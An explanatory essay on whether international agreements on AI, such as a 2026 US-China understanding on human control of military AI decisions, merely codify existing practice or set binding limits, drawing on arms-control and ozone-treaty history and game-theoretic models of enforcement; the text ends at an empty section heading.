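# Thin international agreements on AI: codifying existing practice or setting binding limits

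## What makes an international agreement thin?

President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in any military decision that artificial intelligence (AI) makes, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The Pentagon had already told reporters in June that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The agreement is thin if it doesn't require either side to do anything differently.

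An international agreement is thin if it requires little or nothing of its parties beyond what they would do without it, and substantive if it makes them act in ways, or accept limits, that they otherwise would not. Governments make both kinds in every field, from arms control and trade to the environment and human rights. Raustiala (2005) observed in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that some agreements require demanding policy changes while others "simply ratify the status quo ante". In recent years governments and AI companies have issued a series of declarations and pledges about AI, and much of the argument over them is about whether they are thin or substantive.

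### Depth and the baseline

Depth separates agreements that codify existing practice from those that set binding limits. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defined it, for practical purposes, as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Ideally, they would have measured the share of all the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures, but it is hard to work out what an ideal treaty would yield. Their definition counts what a treaty requires, whether or not the parties deliver it. States comply perfectly with a treaty that requires nothing, while a treaty that requires a 50 percent cut and gets 5 percent is deep despite dismal compliance.

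Whether an agreement counts as thin depends on the baseline, an estimate of what the parties would have done without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so Downs and colleagues proposed approximating it with either the status quo at the time of signing or a projection from the yearly rate of change before signing. They admitted that both are crude.

The choice between these baselines can change whether a treaty counts as thin. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant a year and signs a treaty that limits it to 80 by the fifth year. The treaty's depth is D = B − L, where B is the baseline in the fifth year and L is the limit. If the status quo is the baseline, B is 100 and D is 20, which looks like a real cut. But suppose emissions had been falling by 6 units a year before signing because factories were switching to a cheaper substitute. If that trend is the baseline, B is 100 −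 30 = 70 and D is −10. The country would drop below the limit in the fourth year even without the treaty, so the treaty is thin. If emissions had instead been rising by 4 units a year, B would be 120 and D would be 40, twice the depth measured from the status quo.

The trend is usually the better guide, since the definition concerns what would have happened without the agreement, and practice usually changes over time anyway. But the trend can mislead. Companies that expect a treaty may start cutting during negotiations, which puts part of the treaty's effect in the baseline and makes the treaty look thinner than it was. A trend can also break for reasons unrelated to any agreement.

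In military AI, the two baselines may differ widely. If a human already approves every strike, a promise to keep a human involved has no depth against the status quo. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates an action and a human monitors it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. Measured against that trend, the same promise could come to require a lot.

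In *What Makes International Agreements Work*, O'Brien and Gowan (2012) excluded the many agreements, especially in security, that aim to avoid change. Such agreements have no depth when measured against the status quo, however much restraint they later require. Anyone who uses only that baseline will therefore dismiss as thin every ban on a weapon that nobody has yet built.

An agreement can also be deeper for some parties than for others. O'Brien and Gowan describe agreements in which some states accept heavy obligations and others light ones. Even a uniform limit can have this effect, since a ceiling of 80 units requires no cuts from a country that emits 60.

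### Legal force, precision and verification

An agreement is binding if it creates a legal duty, which a treaty normally does and a joint statement normally does not. Lawyers often call non-binding agreements "soft law", although Guzman and Meyer point out in *International Soft Law* that scholars disagree about why states use it and whether it is a coherent category. Both binding and non-binding agreements can be thin or deep, and nuclear diplomacy has examples of all four combinations.

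| | Thin | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | US-Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms, 1972 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 |
| Non-binding | Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war, 2026 | Reciprocal US and Soviet nuclear withdrawals, 1991 |

The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) was legally binding but placed a very light burden on both sides. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at the existing level. As Downs and colleagues recount, the United States had no such launchers under construction at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles, and the agreement did little to stop either from improving the weapons it had.

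Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, an entire class of weapon. Downs and colleagues count the treaty as deep but are unsure how deep, because the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet political system that soon ceased to exist. They liken the problem to judging NATO's effect by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

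In the Shenzhen declaration, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", A News reported. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same statement in 1985. The three governments can honour the declaration without retiring a warhead or changing a war plan.

The fourth combination surprises people most. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two governments withdrew thousands of warheads from deployment without signing a treaty or arranging inspections. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and both governments had reason to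 want scattered warheads back in storage. Still, it is hard to believe that either side would have gone so far so fast if it had expected nothing from the other. In a similar case from finance, the G20, a group of large economies whose communiqués are not legally binding, decided during the financial crisis to expand the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. O'Brien and Gowan class that decision as narrow but deep.

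Readers also mistake precision for depth, but the 1972 freeze was thin even though it concerned objects that both sides could count. Imprecision leaves an agreement's depth undetermined. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked whether a human would satisfy the November understanding by approving a whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. The first reading probably changes nothing, while the second could slow an army down considerably. The vocabulary offers little help, since people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. When a text allows two readings, each party can pick the one that matches its existing practice, and without a judge or an inspector it is sensible to assume that it will.

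Verification, finally, is how one party checks that another is keeping to the terms. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) examines nearly 200 treaties drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series and treats monitoring as a separate design choice. Some treaties have no monitoring provisions, and some rely on each state to report on itself. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors regularly visit nuclear facilities. Many investment treaties leave monitoring to private firms, which can bring a claim when a government violates the treaty. States also watch one another with satellites and seismic sensors, whether or not a treaty mentions it.

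Deeper agreements tend to have more verification. Koremenos and Raustiala argue that states wanting deeper cooperation usually fear that others will cheat, and so need accurate information, whereas a promise to do what one would do anyway is easy to keep. But verification is not part of the definition, and the 1991 withdrawals were deep without any.

### Codification, and what it can still change

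Codification means writing an existing practice into an agreed text. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler used the word in this sense about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, they concluded that the protocol "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". Their claim is disputed, but it describes the falling-emissions case in the numerical example above.

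International lawyers use "codification" in a related but narrower sense. The statute of the International Law Commission, the body of jurists that the United Nations set up in 1947 to draft treaties, distinguishes codification from "progressive development". Codification means stating precisely and systematically the rules that extensive state practice, precedent and scholarship already support. Progressive development means drafting rules on subjects that the law does not yet regulate, or where there is too little state practice to establish a rule. The 1961 convention on diplomatic relations is mostly codification, since governments had granted each other's ambassadors immunity for centuries.

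The Commission has found it hard in practice to separate codifying custom from making new rules. Custom is unclear in some cases, such as whether immunity covers an ambassador's cook, and whoever writes it down has to decide them. A text that codifies the core of a practice can therefore require something new at its margins, which gives the text some depth for a party whose practice differed there.

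A written agreement can change what governments expect of each other even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Without one, a government that sees a rival keep humans in charge of some decision cannot tell whether this reflects a settled policy, a habit, or a technical limitation that new equipment will soon remove. A shared statement makes the policy explicit, so other governments will expect an explanation if the rival later departs from it. O'Brien and Gowan describe international agreements as "focal points" around which consensus forms, both at home and abroad.

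Writing a practice into an agreement also makes it harder to abandon. A government that could once have dropped the practice quietly now has to break its word, and opponents at home and abroad can quote the promise back at it. This matters only once a government is tempted to drop the practice, so an agreement that requires no change from current practice may still have some depth if that practice would otherwise have eroded. How much is uncertain, because a breach damages a government's reputation only if others notice and care.

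Codifying a practice also turns it from one option among several into the recognised standard, which later negotiators can extend. In 2024 Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which for the United States restated a policy it had published two years earlier. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that the two sides might move to more detailed talks on that understanding. But if current practice is poor, a text that endorses it lets a government or company claim that it already meets the international standard, and reformers then have to argue against an agreed text rather than mere custom.

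### The vocabulary of AI agreements

Applying the same analysis to promises about AI requires a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a rule for "frontier models" will cover different systems from one year to the next. The companies that build them include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People in the field often call these companies "labs", though they are commercial businesses.

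Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and a large training run uses more than 10^25 of them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it stops when its operator tells it to. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a stated threshold.

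If a company already evaluates every frontier model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, an international pledge to run such evaluations codifies its practice. A pledge to withhold any model that fails is harder to classify. It is thin if the company would have withheld the model anyway, even with the product finished and a rival about to launch, and substantive if that competition would otherwise have pushed the company to release it. The company's own safety framework is useful evidence of what it would have done, but not conclusive, because the company can rewrite it.

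## Why do governments so often agree to what they already do?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, although other governments rarely punish them for breaking one. In the early 1990s several scholars argued from this record that cooperation between states depends far less on enforcement than most theorists had assumed. They included the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes and the political scientists Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell. Downs and colleagues called this group the "managerial school" because its members regard a broken treaty as a problem for the parties to manage together.

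In the managerial view, governments seldom violate treaties on purpose. They usually fall short because the treaty is unclear, because they lack the money or staff to comply, or because social and economic conditions have changed in ways they could not control. Punishment does little good in such cases, and the school also thought it impractical. Mitchell pointed out that retaliation is hard to limit to the violator. A country that responds to its neighbour's pollution by polluting more also harms the countries that complied. The Chayeses warned that reprisals can provoke further reprisals and do more harm than the original violation. They preferred better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and above all transparency. They argued that a government has less to gain from a violation if it expects others to find out, whether or not anyone would punish it.

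### Choosing treaties that are easy to keep

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance with treaties was high but thought the managerial school had misread it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds that orchestras with 75 percent fewer rehearsals make no more of them than others, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments choose their treaties too, and few will spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break. High compliance may mean that states would keep any treaty without enforcement, or that they sign only treaties that need little enforcement.

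The rarity of punishment is just as hard to interpret, because a threat that works never has to be carried out (Downs 1998, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*). Governments also settle many disputes privately, but they may do so because they would face a formal process if they failed, much as defendants accept plea bargains because they could face a trial.

The Chayeses, quoted in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), found it inconceivable that foreign ministries would spend so much time negotiating and monitoring treaties unless they expected treaties to constrain them. That effort is good evidence that governments take the text seriously, but a government will work as hard to keep a burdensome obligation out of a treaty as to get one in.

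### How much temptation a treaty can withstand

Downs and colleagues based their case on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation without a higher authority. Two governments do better if both comply than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other complies. They face this choice again every year.

Suppose that mutual compliance is worth *c* a year to each government. A government that cheats gets *t* in the year when it cheats. The other government then abandons the agreement for good, and both get zero from then on. Governments care somewhat less about next year than about this one, so each year of delay multiplies a gain by a discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1. A government that always complies receives

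c + dc + d²c + … = c/(1 − d),

while a government that cheats receives *t* once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

t/c ≤ 1/(1 − d).

If *d* is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent, the right-hand side is 20, so the agreement holds as long as a year of cheating is worth no more than 20 times a year of compliance. For less patient governments, the limit drops to 5 if *d* is 0.8 and to 2 if *d* is 0.5.

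The limit of 20 assumes that the other side would discover the cheating within a year and then give up cooperation forever. Giving up cooperation also harms the government that does the punishing, so only a milder threat may be credible. If that government would stop cooperating for only two years, the cheater would lose only two years of benefits, and the limit would fall to 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 2.85.

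Downs and colleagues applied this reasoning to a tariff treaty between two countries that would each charge 100 percent without one. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment to sustain it. Even endless punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent, which leaves tariffs at about 63 percent. The payoffs are illustrative, so these figures aren't estimates for any real pair of countries. But the example shows that free trade can be out of reach even when both countries want it and are patient.

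The limit exists because, as tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Before signing, each government has set the tariff that suits it best, given what the other charges. Small changes around that level make little difference, so a small cut does a government almost no harm, and it would gain almost nothing by secretly reversing it. Each further cut hurts more than the last, which gives the government more and more to gain by returning to its original tariff. The benefit of better access to the other country's market grows only roughly in proportion to the cut.

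If both countries cut their tariffs by a modest amount *x*, the yearly benefit *c* is close to αx. Under the paper's welfare formula, the temptation to cheat, measured as the extra gain *t* − *c*, is βx². Both α and β are positive constants. Doubling the cut roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the temptation. The ratio of temptation to benefit is about (β/α)x, which rises with the cut until no punishment is long enough to deter cheating.

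Governments that can threaten only a brief and mild response to cheating will get only a shallow treaty, and they often prefer it that way. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the postwar decades, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. Downs and colleagues attribute this weak enforcement to domestic politics. Leaders knew that in a recession, or after a foreign technological breakthrough, domestic industries would offer them a lot of political support in return for protection. They could not predict when this would happen, so they wanted penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the political benefit was large.

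Penalties rose when the commitments became more demanding. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, governments agreed to substantial cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization. They also stopped countries that lost a trade dispute from vetoing the ruling. If the losing country neither ended the violation nor paid compensation, the winner could now retaliate unless every member objected. Downs believes the talks would have failed without these changes.

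### When nobody wants to cheat

Some agreements need no enforcement. If *t* is no larger than *c*, a government gains nothing by breaking the rule even for a year, and the condition above holds however little the government cares about the future. Game theorists call these situations coordination problems. Downs mentions rules for bank transfers between countries, for emergencies at sea and for notifying other states of a nuclear accident. Fearon adds air traffic control, where a country whose planes ignore the agreed procedures puts its own passengers in danger.

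Coordination agreements aren't always thin. If two countries have followed different procedures, at least one must change, which may be expensive, and they may argue for years about whose procedure to adopt. But once they have chosen, both want to stick to it. The main exception, which Downs notes, is a state that has grown stronger since it signed and breaks the rule to force a renegotiation on better terms.

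The managerial school could therefore be right about most treaties but wrong about the most important ones. Game theory does not predict what proportion of agreements are coordination problems rather than prisoner's dilemmas. Downs suspects that the mix changes as an institution ages. Governments that don't yet trust one another begin with what is easy. The early agreements of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, often did little more than state principles or set up forums for talks. If he is right, a survey of young institutions would find little enforcement because they did not need it yet.

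### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs and two colleagues tested whether governments attach more enforcement to deeper agreements. They read the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five contained no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five referred vaguely to something like "appropriate action", and ten specified a sanction, a procedure for imposing one, a fine, or enforcement under domestic law. The small number with specific enforcement provisions is consistent with the managerial school's view. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, found a similar pattern in a random sample of treaties from four fields. About half had provisions for resolving disputes, but fewer than a third of the environmental ones did.

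The researchers then gave each of the fifty agreements one score for enforcement and another for depth. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The deeper agreements had much stronger enforcement.

Their measure of depth is open to doubt, though. They scored each agreement by how far behaviour had changed between the signing and the latest published accounts, not by what the text required. An agreement could therefore score as deep even if the change would have happened without it. The measure also can't show whether governments attach penalties to ambitious terms or whether penalties make governments do more under terms that are no more ambitious than others. Either would count against the claim that enforcement is irrelevant, but only the first supports the argument that governments choose shallow terms because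 they can't or won't enforce deep ones. Downs called the measure "admittedly crude" and his data a small first step.

The correlation also doesn't prove that deep agreements need enforcement, because governments may attach penalties in the mistaken belief that they have to. The best test would compare deep agreements with penalties to equally deep ones without them, but Downs found too few without penalties. He could point only to isolated cases, such as eleven international fisheries commissions whose rules were ambitious but weakly enforced. Governments often ignored those rules.

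The history of oil tankers offers support to both schools. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran far above the legal limit. In 1978 they agreed instead to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Mitchell found almost perfect compliance, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Checking a ship's tanks is much easier than catching it discharging oil in mid-ocean, which fits the managerial emphasis on transparency. But Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Governments had made violations easier to see and costlier at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

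Later work has questioned both sides' premises. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* treats compliance and effectiveness as separate measures, so a rule can do a lot of good even if many states break it. If drivers slow from 80 to 60 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50, they have all changed their behaviour while still breaking the law. A compliance rate, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a rule has worked. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, describes research that credits governments with more ingenuity than Downs and colleagues did. On this view, governments adjust the details of a treaty until it does some real good at a level of compliance they can accept, and so avoid choosing between a deep treaty that many break and a shallow one that everybody keeps.

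Downs and colleagues conceded that new technology, changing prices, political transitions and new ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. When governments banned oil-based drilling fluids in the north-east Atlantic, for instance, it helped greatly that companies had developed water-based ones. A cheap substitute lowers the gain from cheating, so governments can accept a strict rule without strong penalties. It also makes them more likely to change their behaviour without any rule, as may have happened with the Montreal Protocol. But negotiators can't count on an invention, and prices can also move against cooperation. Downs and colleagues thought the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening because the weapons had become relatively cheaper.

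### Disputed terms and unknown costs

Weak enforcement is only one reason agreements end up thin. Governments have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and Fearon argues that theorists of cooperation had neglected this step. Both sides would usually prefer any of many deals to none, but they disagree about which is best. Each may hold out, hoping the other will give in.

Patience makes this problem worse. Governments that care a lot about the future have more to lose from a breakdown, so a deal between them is easier to enforce. But the deal's long-term terms also matter more to them, and a year's delay matters less, so they have more reason to hold out for better terms. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more to a government than the worse one, and both sides discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest outcome possible in the model, they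 have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. If they discount the future by only 5 percent, that chance drops to about 39 percent and the average wait rises to two years. The same change raises the temptation that an agreement can withstand from about 11 times the yearly benefit to about 20.

Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and he admits that his result may not hold if the sides can agree on something in between. Real negotiators do hold out for better terms, however. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the 1950s arms race, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage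 without getting enough in return.

Downs and colleagues cited thin arms agreements such as SALT I as evidence that states avoid deals they can't enforce. Fearon replies that if enforcement had been the obstacle, American and Soviet leaders would have felt trapped and looked hard for ways to make a deeper deal hold, and that Downs and colleagues never showed that they did. He grants that the difficulty of monitoring prevented some serious bargaining before reconnaissance satellites existed, but he thinks the main obstacle was disagreement over the terms for ending the arms race. His objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the link between depth and enforcement. Fearon himself argues that governments have little reason to bargain seriously if they expect no deal to hold, and that they may then sign vague agreements for other political purposes.

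Disagreement over terms can also lead to a thin agreement. Two governments each waiting for the other to give way can still sign a text that leaves the dispute open, since neither gives up its position by signing. Fearon doesn't model this, but it would explain why thin agreements appear even where both sides could easily verify a deeper one.

Governments may also not know what a commitment will cost. Koremenos and Raustiala argue that this uncertainty makes them cautious, so they often negotiate treaties that essentially keep the status quo. A 30 percent cut in some pollutant may cost ten times what a government's advisers predicted, while the government already knows the cost of carrying on as before. A time limit on the agreement can reduce this risk without making the terms shallow. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested this idea on a random sample of agreements and found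 that states set an end date more often when they face more uncertainty.

The number of parties probably matters too. When every country along a sea must consent, the least willing one can limit the agreement to what it would do anyway. Downs and colleagues say this happened with the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement whose negotiators won general consent by giving up any meaningful limit on dumping. They suggested that deep agreements may tend to have few members for this reason, but they did not know whether governments have to choose between depth and broad membership. Bernauer notes that later researchers had not studied this systematically either.

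Finally, leaders benefit from the signing itself. Downs suspects that negotiators often make a text ambiguous on purpose so that they can announce an agreement when they could not have reached a clear one. The managerial school counts ambiguity among the innocent causes of non-compliance and recommends that the parties resolve it through discussion. If Downs is right, those discussions will often fail, because the text is vague exactly where the parties could not agree the first time.

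## What became of earlier thin agreements?

Governments have outgrown some of their thin agreements, kept others for decades and secretly broken at least one. The table compares seven well-known cases. The Washington Naval Treaty, which was deep from the start, provides a contrast.

| Agreement | What the parties already did | What the text added | How they checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
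| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Raced to build battleships | Ceilings on fleets and ship sizes | Little beyond each navy's own announcements | A pause in battleship building, with cheating on ship sizes |
| Hotline, 1963 | Sent urgent messages through embassies | A direct teleprinter line | Hourly test messages | Regular use in crises |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | The US had stopped adding launchers; the Soviet Union had not | A five-year freeze on launchers | Satellites and other remote means | A steep rise in warheads |
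| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Harassed each other's ships | Rules against harassment | Yearly meetings of the two navies | Fewer dangerous encounters |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The US had given up the weapons; the Soviet Union had not | A total ban | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| SALT II, 1979 | Planned larger arsenals | Ceilings that mostly fitted those plans | Satellites and counting rules | Never in force, but largely observed for years |
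| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Some countries had begun to cut CFCs | A 50 percent cut by the late 1990s | National reports and air samples | A near-complete phase-out |

### SALT and the warheads it left out

SALT I limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that the United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. Submarine tubes could rise from 656 to 710 on the American side and from 740 to 950 on the Soviet side if each government dismantled older launchers in exchange. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads.

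On paper, the freeze on silos constrained the Soviet Union much more than the United States. The American total had not changed since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding some 200 land-based missiles a year, according to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. At that rate, the freeze would have prevented about 1,000 launchers over the agreement's five years. American officials made this case in *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), but conceded that the Soviet Union might not have planned to go any higher, in which case the freeze was thin for both sides.

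The agreement's biggest omission was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. A country with MIRVs can double or triple its warheads without building new silos. The United States had been testing them since 1968. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, warned President Richard Nixon's advisers in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of the talks would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger's (2016) history of the negotiations, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, takes its title from this warning.

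Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, did not want a ban, because they expected MIRVs to restore American superiority. In April 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Each proposal suited the government that made it, because the Americans finished their tests that summer and the Soviets had yet to start theirs. Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to be refused. Difficulty of verification is a poor excuse for the failure to agree on a ban, since the US government's outside advisers thought that American intelligence could monitor one without inspectors. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, also concludes that a ban on flight tests could have been monitored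 and that the United States preferred to keep its freedom of action.

In 1972 the permitted American missiles could carry about 5,900 warheads and the permitted Soviet missiles about 3,700. Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep this lead for the length of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union also deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and were soon adding about 500 land-based warheads a year. By then Kissinger was privately predicting "an unbelievable strategic problem". He returned to Moscow to seek limits but had little left to offer in exchange.

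SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did nothing to stop the most important competition of the decade, which was to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile (MIRVs). A ban on MIRVs was still possible at the time. Kieninger goes further and says that the agreement "spurred the arms race", which probably claims too much. The cap on launchers did make each extra warhead per launcher more valuable, but the American MIRV programme began before the agreement, and the Soviet Union had good reason to copy it.

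SALT II, which the two governments signed in June 1979, did cover MIRVs, but its limits were generous. Downs and colleagues calculate that it required real cuts in launchers and bombers while allowing the number of land-based missiles with MIRVs to grow by 40 percent by 1985. Counting cruise missiles on bombers, total weapons could rise by 50 to 70 percent. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat on the "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides had planned to build. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never entered into force. Yet both countries largely kept to it, as Watt (2022) notes in *SALT I and SALT II treaties*. They had little reason to break limits that fit their plans so closely. The treaty still imposed some constraint, and in 1985 President Reagan retired a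 missile submarine to stay under one of its limits. He abandoned the treaty the following year.

### Did SALT lead to the deep cuts?

The INF Treaty reversed the pattern. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and each let the other's officers in to watch. The Federation of American Scientists counts 749 American inspections and 554 Soviet and Russian ones by June 1994. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each had 10,000 to 12,000 warheads that year, according to NTI, although the treaty's counting rules left some weapons out. The parties finished the cuts on schedule in December 2001.

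The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) credits SALT I with having "set the stage" for these reductions. By the 1980s, negotiators could build on the two governments' 1972 promise not to interfere with the satellites monitoring them, a commission set up that year to discuss suspected violations, and years of practice at defining and counting launchers. Likewise, NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* describes the INF inspections as an example for START I and for the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

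But fifteen years passed between SALT I and the INF Treaty, and progress was uneven. In 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet position then changed with the country's leadership. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, accepted inspections and lopsided cuts that his predecessors had refused.

Sceptics go further and attribute the deep cuts to the Soviet collapse. That doesn't fit the INF Treaty, whose deadline for destroying the last missiles was June 1991, six months before the Soviet Union dissolved. The objection is much stronger for START I. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* points out that the Soviet Union ceased to exist five months after signing it, so the cuts were left to successor states that could hardly afford the old arsenal. Russia would surely have scrapped many of those weapons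 anyway. The treaty still mattered for the United States, which had no such budget crisis, and it gave both sides a way to monitor the scrapping. On balance, SALT looks less like a cause of the cuts than a source of methods that were available when a Soviet leader wanted to use them.

The deep treaties did not last either. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. New START, the last of the series, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, but inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*, an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV. Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

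In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The Shenzhen declaration in November set no new limits to replace the old ones.

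### How the Montreal Protocol became strict

The ozone treaties also began thin. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked governments to cooperate on research and set no limits. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 percent and finally by half.

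The Montreal Protocol called for CFC use to be cut by half. Downs and colleagues cite the economist Scott Barrett, who argued that the protocol may not have improved much on what governments would have done separately. Skin cancer was costly and CFCs were fairly cheap to replace, so a rich country could gain from cutting them even if nobody else did. Downs and colleagues add that most of the cutbacks in emissions came before ratification, though by then producers could see the limits coming. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, six months after governments signed the protocol and nine months before it took effect. DuPont was also responding to new scientific findings about ozone loss, so its decision doesn't show how much the treaty contributed.

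However deep the Montreal Protocol was in 1987, its parties later tightened it. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992, the industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The parties could move so fast because the modest 1987 text included an unusual rule for tightening its limits. Under most treaties, a stricter limit is an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol keeps this procedure for adding new chemicals, but the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They first try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption; since London, it has had to include majorities of both the developing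 and the industrial countries. An adjustment needs no ratification and binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. The protocol also requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists and engineers.

The protocol's trade rules penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting to them. A country outside the treaty would lose both suppliers and customers, and the loss would grow with each new member. The rules also removed the main incentive to stay out, which was the chance to take over production that members had given up. Barrett himself later credited these restrictions with much of the treaty's success. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching,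 and China and India soon joined the treaty.

Industry also found replacements faster than most people expected in 1987, so each tightening was easier to meet than it would have been a few years earlier. But a firm deadline gave companies a reason to invest in replacements, and the adjustment rule let governments set a stricter deadline as soon as the replacements appeared.

Compliance checks rely mainly on governments' own reports, but CFCs stay in the air for decades, and anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

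### A telephone line and rules for captains

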